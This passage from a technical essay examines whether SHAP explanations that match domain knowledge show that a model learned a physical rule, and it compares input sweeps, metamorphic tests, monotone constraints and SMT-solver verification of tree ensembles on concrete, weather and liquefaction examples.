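Interaction values alone could not distinguish between two situations. In the first, a model predicts 1 if either of two features is high, and both are, so each makes the other unnecessary. In the second, a model predicts 1 only if both features are high, but the second is low, which stops the first from affecting the prediction. The interaction value is −0.25 in both cases, and methods that used only the first feature's own effect and the sign of its interaction never distinguished them. When Oh also used the total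 attribution of all the other features, k-SII classified between 88 and 91 per cent of all test cases correctly, so the SHAP values together contained information that no single value did.

This matters for the fourth premise because models that behave differently can produce the same SHAP value. In random forests trained on four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and nearly the same size. In between 45 and 57 per cent of these pairs, the two features got different labels for how they acted. For example, one might be "standalone" and the other "amplified" by other features.

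### A forecasting network and the equations behind it

Oh's formulas are simple and involve no physics. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested recovery on Lorenz-63, a physical system whose equations are known exactly. Edward Lorenz published its three equations in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid. The system is chaotic, so small differences between two starting states can grow quickly. Plotted over time, its states form two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. In the unstable region between them, a small push can decide which lobe the system enters next.

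Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, and its R² on held-out data was 0.9999. They then calculated, from the equations alone, how each of the three variables affects the later value of each variable. Explanation methods measure different things, so the researchers calculated three sets of reference values. One gives the effect of a small change in a variable. The other two give each variable's contribution to the outcome, and the one that corresponds to SHAP adds up effects along a path from the average state to the current one.

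They compared seven explanation methods with these references at 500 states. When the reference was built for the same kind of contribution, the signs agreed in 90–100 per cent of cases, excluding the smallest quarter of effects. Agreement fell to 65–76 per cent against a reference built for a different kind. The correlation between the sizes of the effects fell much further, from 0.86–0.99 (excluding one method) to 0.19–0.33.

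This is another favourable result for SHAP, provided that users don't read the SHAP values of a single case as slopes. Bilodeau's theorem is a reason to avoid that reading. For example, a model that predicts 2x has a slope of +2 everywhere, but if x averages zero, the SHAP value at x = −1 is −2.

A second result is a stronger reason not to trust a matching plot just because the model is accurate. The network's forecasts were best in the stable lobes, but its explanations agreed least with the physics there. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors do not grow quickly in the lobes, so a network can respond to its inputs in many wrong ways and still forecast well. In the unstable region, the forecasts were worse, but the network's responses were closer to the true ones. Their measure of agreement combines the sign and relative size of the effects, so poor agreement does not necessarily mean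 that the network got the signs wrong.

In terms of the fourth premise, models without the rule can easily be mistaken for models with it in a stable region. The same may be true of a dataset of concrete mixes that mostly follow a few standard recipes. A model could predict their strengths well without responding correctly to a change in any one ingredient.

Lorenz-63 is an unusually easy case, with three variables and known equations. For real weather models, Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons with opposite results. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that, for the storm Xynthia, a neural network and a physics-based model were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that another network, GraphCast, overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold. Both comparisons used slopes instead of SHAP values. GraphCast's slopes were numerically exact,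 so the explanation was faithful and the error was in what the model had learned.

### A known effect with its sign reversed

In *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), standard versions of SHAP did much worse. Ng and colleagues simulated two medical datasets, each with 800 training cases and 200 test cases. In the first, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer. Both also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. In the second, diet score and hours of sleep raise body mass index, which in turn raises the risk of heart disease. (The numbers are invented, so a higher diet score is harmful here.)

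They compared several versions of SHAP with a reference. Independent SHAP and Kernel SHAP are standard versions, and Causal SHAP is their own:

| Feature | True effect on risk | Reference | Independent SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoking | Raises | 5.22 | 3.95 | 3.24 | 5.35 |
| Stress | Raises | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | None | – | 1.82 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
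| Diet score | Raises, through body mass index | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Hours of sleep | Raises, through body mass index | 3.64 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 2.24 |

Independent SHAP gave diet score a value as large as the reference value but with the opposite sign. It also attributed more to coffee than to stress.

The test measures how well SHAP recovers the causes, not how faithfully it describes the model, and its reference is open to question. Ng and colleagues obtained the reference by applying SHAP to a smaller set of features that left out body mass index, but the standard versions explained a model that included it. Diet affects risk only through body mass index, so a perfect model with access to both would not use diet, and the correct interventional SHAP value for diet would be zero. The value of −0.55 may accurately describe a model that learned a small spurious effect, even though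 it misstates diet's effect on people.

The scores also seem to describe a single case. The reference score for smoking is about 20 times that for stress, although smoking's coefficient in the formula is less than twice as large and the two features vary by the same amount. One negative score does not show that the colours would be reversed across a whole row of a summary plot.

The coffee result is a more familiar kind of failure. In the simulation, coffee consumption is twice smoking plus stress, with a little noise, and risk is twice smoking plus 1.2 times stress, with more noise. Coffee is therefore a nearly perfect summary of the two causes, and a random forest like the one Ng and colleagues used can need fewer splits if it splits on coffee. If the forest did so, SHAP's attribution to coffee was correct. Applying SHAP to the true formula as well as the forest, as Oh did, would have shown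 whether the attribution came from the forest or from SHAP itself.

Causal SHAP's zero for coffee is not evidence about the forest either. The method estimates a causal diagram from the data, then multiplies each feature's score by a weight based on the strength of its causal paths to the outcome. A feature without such a path gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily. This is a disadvantage for checking a model, because a plot that gives zero to every feature without a causal role would agree with domain knowledge whether or not the model did, so a bad model is more likely to produce a match.

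### How data scientists read explanations

In practice, a person judges whether the colours agree with the rule, although "match" has so far meant that they objectively do. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how well people make such judgements.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used an additive model whose effects can be read directly from graphs. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which created a spike in predicted income at that age. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the age problem. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6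 out of 7. One participant using the additive model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience followed. About half saw the real charts. The other 97 saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important and vice versa. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable, how ready they thought the model was for use, or how often they voiced suspicions. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready.

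If readers accept a scrambled chart about as often as a real one, their verdict that a chart "looks reasonable" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio may not be exactly 1. With about 100 people, the survey could have missed a modest difference, and the drop in their confidence in the model shows that they noticed something.

Few participants understood the charts. Although they had a tutorial, only 1.9 per cent could accurately describe the score axis of the chart that ranks features across the whole dataset. The figure was the same for dependence plots and their equivalent in the additive model. About half misunderstood these charts completely. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

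People who had used machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. However, the negative correlation between experience and confidence in the model was weak (−0.27), and Kaur and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

Engineers checking a model of concrete may do better, because they know far more about concrete than these participants knew about the income data. The survey also rearranged names in charts of importance and of single predictions, not the colours of a summary plot. Direct evidence about engineers is scarce. *Explainable artificial intelligence in construction engineering and management* (Naghdi, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 journal articles and finds that SHAP is a common choice. It lists limited human evaluation and weak validation across contexts among the field's main problems.

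People can also misjudge explanations when they use several together. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes participants who drew a conclusion from one chart that the chart did not support, then looked to other charts for confirmation. One ranked the features using individual conditional expectation curves, which are not meant for ranking, and took a feature importance chart as proof that the ranking was right. Another found that the importance chart conflicted with an earlier conclusion, said that it made no sense, and went back to relying on the curves. The study links this behaviour to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and dismiss evidence that doesn't. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

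The same risk arises when a researcher draws a SHAP plot and a partial dependence plot of the same model and counts their agreement as a second confirmation. Oh points out that agreement between two explanation methods can't by itself show that either is faithful.

### Forced goodness and explanations after the fact

Naser (2021), an engineer, criticises this kind of reasoning in *An engineer's guide to eXplainable Artificial Intelligence and Interpretable Machine Learning*, warning against "forced goodness". Just as correlation doesn't imply causation, a good fit can give a false sense that the model supports an inference about the real system. The fit is forced in the sense that training searches for a function that fits the recorded cases. A close fit shows that this search succeeded, but it doesn't show that the function resembles the mechanism.

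Naser's remedy is to examine the model with methods that include SHAP and partial dependence plots. This is better than reporting accuracy alone, but the plots can also have a forced goodness. If the data contain the expected trend, training forces the trend into the model, and the model's plot then shows it.

Readers can also make a plot seem to match domain knowledge by explaining the result after they have seen it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant approved of the model because it "correctly" gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". That explanation is plausible, but so is the opposite one, that losing a partner's earnings makes people poorer, and a reader who can think of both will accept a plot showing either result.

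Results for concrete can also be explained whichever way they turn out. In the study of alkali-activated slag by He et al., coarse aggregate at first lowered predicted strength, but its contribution later became weakly positive. An engineer could have attributed the first result to the weak zone where the binder meets the stone, and the second to stones stopping cracks from spreading. He et al. instead looked for a cause in the data.

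Explaining away mismatches after the fact makes a match weaker evidence, because some mismatches are then counted as matches. In the illustrative example, 10 per cent of models with the rule and 20 per cent of models without it produce a mismatch. If a reader explains away half of these, 95 per cent of models with the rule and 90 per cent of models without it count as matches, and a match raises confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent. If a reader treats every match as validation and every mismatch as a new discovery, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because no plot could count against the model.

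### Writing predictions down before plotting

The remedy is to write down the expected directions, and what would count as failure, before making the plot. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's outcomes in advance. Before analyzing their own survey, Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and the comparisons they would make. They reported a change of statistical test and kept the results on experience, which they had not registered, separate. One of their participants also saw the need for this preparation, saying it is hard to judge what a tool shows "if I go in without a hypothesis".

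For a concrete model, a written record might contain entries like these:

| Feature | Expected pattern | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Curing age | SHAP values rise up to 28 days, then level off | The average at 28 days is no higher than at 7 days |
| Water-cement ratio | SHAP values fall throughout | The average rises between any two neighbouring fifths of the mixes, ordered by ratio |
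| Coarse aggregate | No expectation | Nothing, and no result counts as a match |

The last row is as useful as the others because it prevents a researcher from finding a reason for the result afterward and counting it as confirmation. An unexpected pattern can still suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes new data or a different method.

The record should also include which model the researcher will plot, which version of SHAP and what background data they will use, and which other features the rule holds fixed. Without these details, someone who gets a mismatch can switch from interventional to conditional values, drop a correlated feature or retrain with a new seed, and report only the version that matches. Since a correct model can have a reversed row, the record should also include how the researcher will tell a suppressor from an error. For the quark-gluon study, for instance, it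 could have included a commitment to rerun the network with only the jet width changed.

Writing a prediction down stops the second probability from rising, but can't bring it below the level set by the data. Anyone who has seen the raw correlations in Hossain's concrete data can confidently predict the colours for the water-cement ratio, even if they know nothing about concrete. A prediction is more informative if a model without the rule would probably fail it. It might specify a size as well as a direction, such as how far strength should fall when extra water raises the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6, because few models would get close to the right figure by accident.

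A match also raises confidence more when the rule and the raw data disagree about a feature. In Christchurch, few of the most strongly shaken training sites had spread, so a model that only followed the sample would tend to associate strong shaking with safety. If a model trained on those sites had still shown risk rising with shaking, and no training setting had forced it to, that match would have raised confidence far more than the matches for the river and the groundwater.

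## Testing the rule directly

The fifth premise is that what holds for the plotted cases holds over the whole input range, most of which a SHAP plot leaves out. But an engineer can run the model on any input values. To check whether stronger shaking ever lowers the predicted risk, the engineer can increase the shaking, keep the other inputs fixed and run the model again.

### Changing one input at a time

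An input sweep repeats this for many cases. The analyst moves one feature through its range in small steps, keeps the case's other features at their recorded values and notes the prediction at each step, which gives one curve per case. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced these individual conditional expectation curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because their average, the partial dependence plot, can hide opposite effects. In their simulation, one more unit of a feature raised the outcome by 5 in half the cases and lowered it by 5 in the rest. The partial dependence plot of a boosted-tree model fitted to these data was almost flat, although the separate curves clearly rose or fell.

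To check a directional rule, the analyst counts the curves that move in the wrong direction at any point. In the 90/10 example, where the SHAP row showed no violation, a tenth of the curves would fall. Recording the size of each fall also helps, because tree-based models' predictions change in steps and even a trivial dip counts as a reversal.

Kumar ran such a sweep on models of the Christchurch data, increasing the shaking for 120 combinations of groundwater depth, distance and slope. In the XGBoost models without constraints, all 120 curves contained a reversal. This is further evidence that sparse data doesn't explain the reversals, although some of them may be small.

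Sweeps can also test a rule's functional form. Under the fitted version of Abrams' law, raising the water-cement ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts strength by 10 per cent. A sweep shows whether the model's predicted strength for each mix falls by that much, provided the analyst changes the water content and recalculates every feature that depends on it.

The ends of a curve can describe cases that don't exist, so Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at the case's recorded value. In their white wine example, the quality predicted by a neural network rose with pH on average. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted quality fell and then rose, but no such wine in the data had a pH in the range where it rose. A reversal near the dots is more concerning than one far from them.

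Finding no reversals is weaker evidence than finding some. If 120 randomly chosen curves all obey the rule, up to 2.5 per cent of all curves could still break it, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### When the expected answer may be wrong

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They change an input, predict at least the direction in which the program's output should change, and see whether it does. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a neural network that predicts river flow from weather records. They trained the network on 671 river basins in the United States and compared it with two conventional models, whose equations describe how a basin stores and releases water.

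With 10 per cent more rain, every model predicted more flow, as expected. The other test raised the temperature by 1 °C. In low, warm basins with little snow, this should reduce the flow because more water evaporates. The conventional models mostly predicted a reduction, but the network often predicted an increase, especially during floods. It had fitted the recorded flows in these basins very well, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

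When Reichert and colleagues retrained the network on only the 211 lowest basins, its response to warming became mostly negative. The direction of the response therefore depended on which basins were in the training data, and the larger dataset produced the less plausible result.

They do not treat the experts' expectation as certain. The conventional models are built on the same expert knowledge, so their agreement with the expectation does not independently confirm it. The network might also have learned from warmer basins how vegetation and soil change the flow. But if it had learned a real effect, the sign would probably not depend so heavily on which basins it was trained on.

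A failed test counts against a model only if the rule applies to the input. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for this. The rule must have a physical or software basis, its preconditions must hold for the input, and the physical set-up must still make sense after the change to the input. The tolerance must be larger than the numerical error of the measurement.

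Li and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts fluid flow around a cylinder. Its typical error was about 2 per cent, but its violation of mirror symmetry was roughly ten times as large. They class this as a stress test rather than a broken law, because the conditions for exact symmetry hold only approximately. For air flowing past a wing, they rejected one candidate rule because it applies only to fluids that don't compress.

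Abrams' law, too, applies only to concrete that builders can compact fully. A little more water can strengthen a mix that is too dry to compact, so a model that predicts this has not made a mistake.

### Holding out whole regimes

To test whether predictions stay accurate in new conditions, a researcher can hold out a whole range of conditions from training, such as every case with a certain combination of values, and compare the predictions with the outcomes there. An ordinary random test set doesn't provide outcomes from new conditions.

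Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues did this with their simulated steel channels, and the tuned random forest went from best to worst. Its median error rose from 684 to 14,241, while the simple linear model's rose only from 3,833 to 4,713, so the result was not just due to a few very bad predictions dominating the root mean square error. The forest also did badly on some combinations in the middle of the range, where it had training data on either side.

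To test a domain rule, it is natural to hold out the data at one end of the range of the rule's feature. For example, a researcher could train a concrete model without the wettest fifth of the mixes and then predict their strength. A tree-based model's predictions level off beyond the training range, so it would satisfy the directional rule there but still overestimate the strength of the wettest mixes. This error would show only when the predictions were compared with the measured strengths of the held-out mixes.

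This test is harder to set up for Christchurch because holding out the most strongly shaken sites also means holding out particular parts of the city. Data from another earthquake would provide a better test.

### Building the rule into the model

A monotone constraint enforces a directional rule during training. As the algorithm grows each tree, it rejects splits that would move the prediction in the forbidden direction and limits the values further down the tree. Every tree, and therefore their sum, satisfies the rule for all inputs. A matching SHAP row is not evidence that such a model learned the rule from the data, because the constraint guarantees the direction.

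The loss of accuracy is more informative, because it shows how far the rule conflicts with the data. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured the usual loss on five loan and bankruptcy datasets, using three boosted-tree programs. The constraints were rules such as "More debt relative to income never lowers the risk of default". The AUC, the ranking measure that Vent and colleagues used for their jet classifiers, fell by at most 2.9 per cent. It hardly changed on a dataset with more than 800,000 training loans and three constrained features. The largest losses were on the data about Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. The error in the predicted probabilities rose by about 13 per cent on the same data, so a small loss in AUC can accompany a larger loss on another measure.

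Constraining groundwater depth, distance and shaking lowered accuracy by 13 points in Kumar's study. Always predicting "no" would be correct for the 58 per cent of sites that did not spread, so the constraints removed more than half of the original model's advantage over that baseline. Shaking probably accounts for most of the loss, because constraining it alone in another type of model lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

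*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) reports that a similar correction to a Christchurch model lowered its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, or 9 per cent. That is about three times Koklev's largest loss, although accuracy and AUC are not directly comparable. Koklev explains that constraints reduce performance little when the underlying relationships already follow them and more when they don't, and the Christchurch data evidently don't follow the rules.

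### Four written rules

A constraint can fix the direction of a feature's effect, but some rules are about the level of the prediction or about several features at once. Formal verification can check these rules too. Kumar used it on models of 7,291 Christchurch sites with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest river bank or similar open face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration. The models had to satisfy four rules:

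| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A. Groundwater | If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model does not predict spreading |
| B. Shaking | Stronger shaking, with the other features fixed, never lowers the predicted risk |
| C. Distance | If the site is more than 2.5 km from an open face and shaking is below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading |
| D. Flat ground | The same as rule C, but only where the slope is below 0.1% |

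"Predicts spreading" means that the log-odds are above zero, which is equivalent to a probability above 50 per cent. Rule D is a weaker version of rule C, so any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether a model that breaks C does so even on flat ground, where spreading is least likely.

### How a tree becomes a formula

Each split in a decision tree is an "if" statement, so a whole tree is a set of nested "if" statements with a number at every end point. Kumar illustrates the method with a model of two small trees. Let g be the groundwater depth in metres, p the peak ground acceleration in g and d the distance in kilometres:

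tree 1 = if g < 2.5, then (0.3 if p < 0.42, otherwise 0.5); otherwise (−0.1 if p < 0.42, otherwise 0.05)

tree 2 = 0.2 if d < 1.0, otherwise −0.3

The model's log-odds are tree 1 + tree 2. To check rule A, one asks for the opposite of what the rule requires: is there any site with g > 5 and tree 1 + tree 2 > 0? If g is above 5, it can't be below 2.5, so only the second half of tree 1 matters. That leaves four possible totals:

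| | d < 1.0 | d ≥ 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **p < 0.42** | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| **p ≥ 0.42** | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Two of the totals are above zero, so the model breaks the rule. One violation is a site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and shaking of 0.45 g. If the 0.2 in tree 2 were −0.1, the totals in the first column would be −0.20 and −0.05, so none of the four totals would be above zero. This would prove that the model follows rule A for every site, including depths, distances and levels of shaking that nobody tried.

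The real model has 100 trees with 2,380 end points, far too many to work through by hand. Kumar gave the formula to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any set of values can meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Z3 uses each condition to rule out whole branches, as in the step from g > 5 to the second half of tree 1, instead of trying the inputs one by one. If some values meet all the conditions, Z3 returns them as a violation. If no values do, the rule holds throughout the stated range, which here covers all but two of the sites. Kumar confirmed each violation by running the original model.

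Rule B takes more work to check because it compares two predictions for sites that differ only in shaking. Putting the whole model into the formula twice took 480 seconds for the constrained XGBoost model, while checking its trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output falls as shaking rises, the sum of the outputs can't fall either. But a tree that fails this check doesn't prove that the whole model breaks the rule, because a larger rise in another tree at the same point may offset the fall.

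The method could also test the ceiling on critical temperature in Heusler alloys, which a SHAP plot could not do. Hilgers and colleagues' model consists of decision trees, so a solver could search for any combination of inputs whose predicted temperature exceeds the constant C times the magnetic moment.

### What the solver found

Kumar tested XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with some pairwise interactions, like the model in the 2015 pneumonia study.

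| Model | Accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, no constraints | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

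Constraining three features in XGBoost fixed only rule B. The constraint on groundwater ensures that greater depth never raises the risk, but not that the risk is low enough at 5 metres. The solver found a violation at a depth of 5.014 metres, only 11 metres from the river, where the other features kept the predicted probability at about 56 per cent. A researcher who checked only the directions of the constraints would have missed this violation.

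The EBM with all four features constrained broke rule A by a very small margin, with a predicted probability of 50.3 per cent at 5.003 metres. The EBM's larger formula also took longer to check. One query took 1,331 seconds, while most of the XGBoost queries took less than a second.

### Groundwater at 5.65 metres

For the XGBoost model without constraints, the solver constructed a site that breaks rule A by a wide margin. The groundwater is 5.65 metres deep, but the model gives a 91 per cent probability of spreading. The SHAP values for the site are these:

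| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

The four contributions add up to 2.68 and the log-odds are 2.31, so the base value is about −0.37. Deep groundwater should lower the risk, and its contribution is negative, so someone checking only signs would count this site as a match for groundwater. But that contribution ranks last of the four, and with the others unchanged, it would have to be −2.43 or lower for the model to satisfy the rule.

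Kumar argues that an engineer would read the explanation as "close to a free face, strong shaking, steep slope" and find it reasonable. That is doubtful, because 1.21 kilometres is not close to a river in this setting. In the additive model that Hsiao and colleagues trained on the same earthquake, distance already lowers the risk at about half a kilometre. An attentive engineer might have questioned the +1.67. Anyone who knew rule A could also see the violation from the groundwater depth and the prediction alone, so the solver's main advantage is that it found the site.

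Kumar's SHAP dependence plot for shaking did reveal the violation of rule B, as the average SHAP value drops sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, where it should rise. Unlike the plot, the solver found a specific pair of inputs that break the rule and proved that no such pair exists for the constrained models.

### A violation that 1.6 billion points missed

Kumar also compared the solver with a brute-force search. The search ran the XGBoost model on 1.6 billion combinations, using 200 evenly spaced values for each of the four features. It took 184 seconds and found no violation of rule C. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, at a distance of 2.501 kilometres and with a predicted probability of 54 per cent.

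The search missed the violations because they lie in a strip only 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the river, and the search moved in steps of about 16.5 metres. Placing a test point between each pair of neighbouring splits would solve this, since the model's prediction can change only at a split. But 100 trees with 2,380 end points have 2,280 splits. If these were all different and spread evenly over the four features, covering every combination would take about 106 billion test points.

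The violation in this strip may not matter. Only four recorded sites meet the conditions of rule C, and none of them spread. An engineer might reasonably ignore a 54 per cent prediction for a strip of nearly flat ground 5 metres wide.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) points out that one violation does not show how much of the input space is affected. Their method divides the input space at the model's splits and counts the regions in which changing only certain features can shift the output by more than a chosen amount. The count is approximate, with a guaranteed limit on the error, and they tested it on models with up to 100 trees. To test a directional rule, an engineer would count only the regions where the output can shift in the wrong direction. The count gives a 5-metre strip as much weight as a large area, so the engineer would also need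 to know how big the regions are and how many real sites they contain. The paper also describes an earlier method that looks for violations close to the data.

The objection is much weaker for rules A and B. The model broke rule A with 91 per cent confidence at 5.65 metres, and it broke rule B in all 120 sweeps.

### Thresholds that someone chose

Rules A, C and D depend on thresholds that Kumar set for Christchurch. Earlier research had found that liquefaction has little effect at the surface when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, so Kumar chose 5 metres to be cautious. The 2.5-kilometre threshold is beyond the furthest documented spreading in the city, and the 0.35 g threshold is just below the weakest shaking at which spreading occurred. Kumar says engineers elsewhere should set their own thresholds.

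The XGBoost model without constraints broke the rule at all seven groundwater thresholds Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres. But the choice of threshold could matter for the EBM with all four features constrained, which failed by 3 millimetres of depth and 0.3 percentage points of probability. The results table lists both this failure and the 91 per cent prediction as "Broken", so a report of a violation should include its size. Rule B has no threshold, so its results do not depend on where one is set.

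### When the data disagree with the rule

If a model performs worse when it is made to follow the rules, the rules may depend on a variable the model doesn't have. In Christchurch, for example, sites with shallow groundwater and strong shaking should be among the most dangerous, but Hsiao and colleagues found that only 2 of the 35 training sites with groundwater shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking over 0.51 g had spread laterally. They suspect that soil type, which the model did not include, protected the others.

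They edited their EBM by hand to follow domain knowledge, replacing the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance where these contradicted it and adjusting some of the interactions. Accuracy fell from 80 to 75 per cent. The changes corrected 56 predictions in the test data but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading at sites where none had occurred.

Site 2639 is one of these. It is 90 metres from the river, had shaking of 0.52 g, and did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, and the combination of distance and shaking contributed −3.7. After the correction, the same combination contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the corrected model's reasoning because it agrees with domain knowledge. If soil type protected the site, the corrected model accounts for shaking better, even though its prediction for this site is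 worse.

The SHAP summary plot of the corrected model has the expected colours for shaking. The model's curves had been redrawn to follow the rule, so this match shows only that the correction worked.

A researcher could test the missing-variable explanation by measuring how much accuracy the model loses under the constraint, with and without the suspected variable. If soil type causes the conflict, adding it should make the loss much smaller. The four soil measurements in the earlier Christchurch study did not change the direction of the effect for shaking, so adding them would probably not reduce the loss much.

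### What a proof leaves open

Kumar notes that a proof shows how the model behaves, not how the ground behaves. It also covers only the written rules and the stated range of inputs. A model that always answers "no spreading" satisfies all four rules, because it never predicts spreading and its prediction never falls. It would be right for 58 per cent of the Christchurch sites. The EBM with all four features constrained satisfied three of the rules and was only 9 percentage points more accurate. A proof is most useful alongside a measure of accuracy, preferably taken in a regime the model has not seen.

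The best test depends on what someone means by saying that a model has learned a rule:

| Meaning of "learned the rule" | Test | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The average trend is right | Partial dependence or accumulated local effects | The average prediction moves in the right direction, possibly with exceptions |
| The direction is right for every input | Input sweeps to find violations; a monotone constraint or formal verification to exclude them | Sweeps: no violation in the cases tried. Constraint or proof: no violation in the range covered |
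| A condition or ceiling always holds | Formal verification of the whole prediction | No input in the stated range breaks it |
| The functional form is right | Input sweeps that compare the size of each change with the formula | The changes have the right size in the cases tried |
| Predictions stay right outside the training conditions | Held-out regimes, then data from new places or laboratories | The predictions are accurate in the regimes tested |
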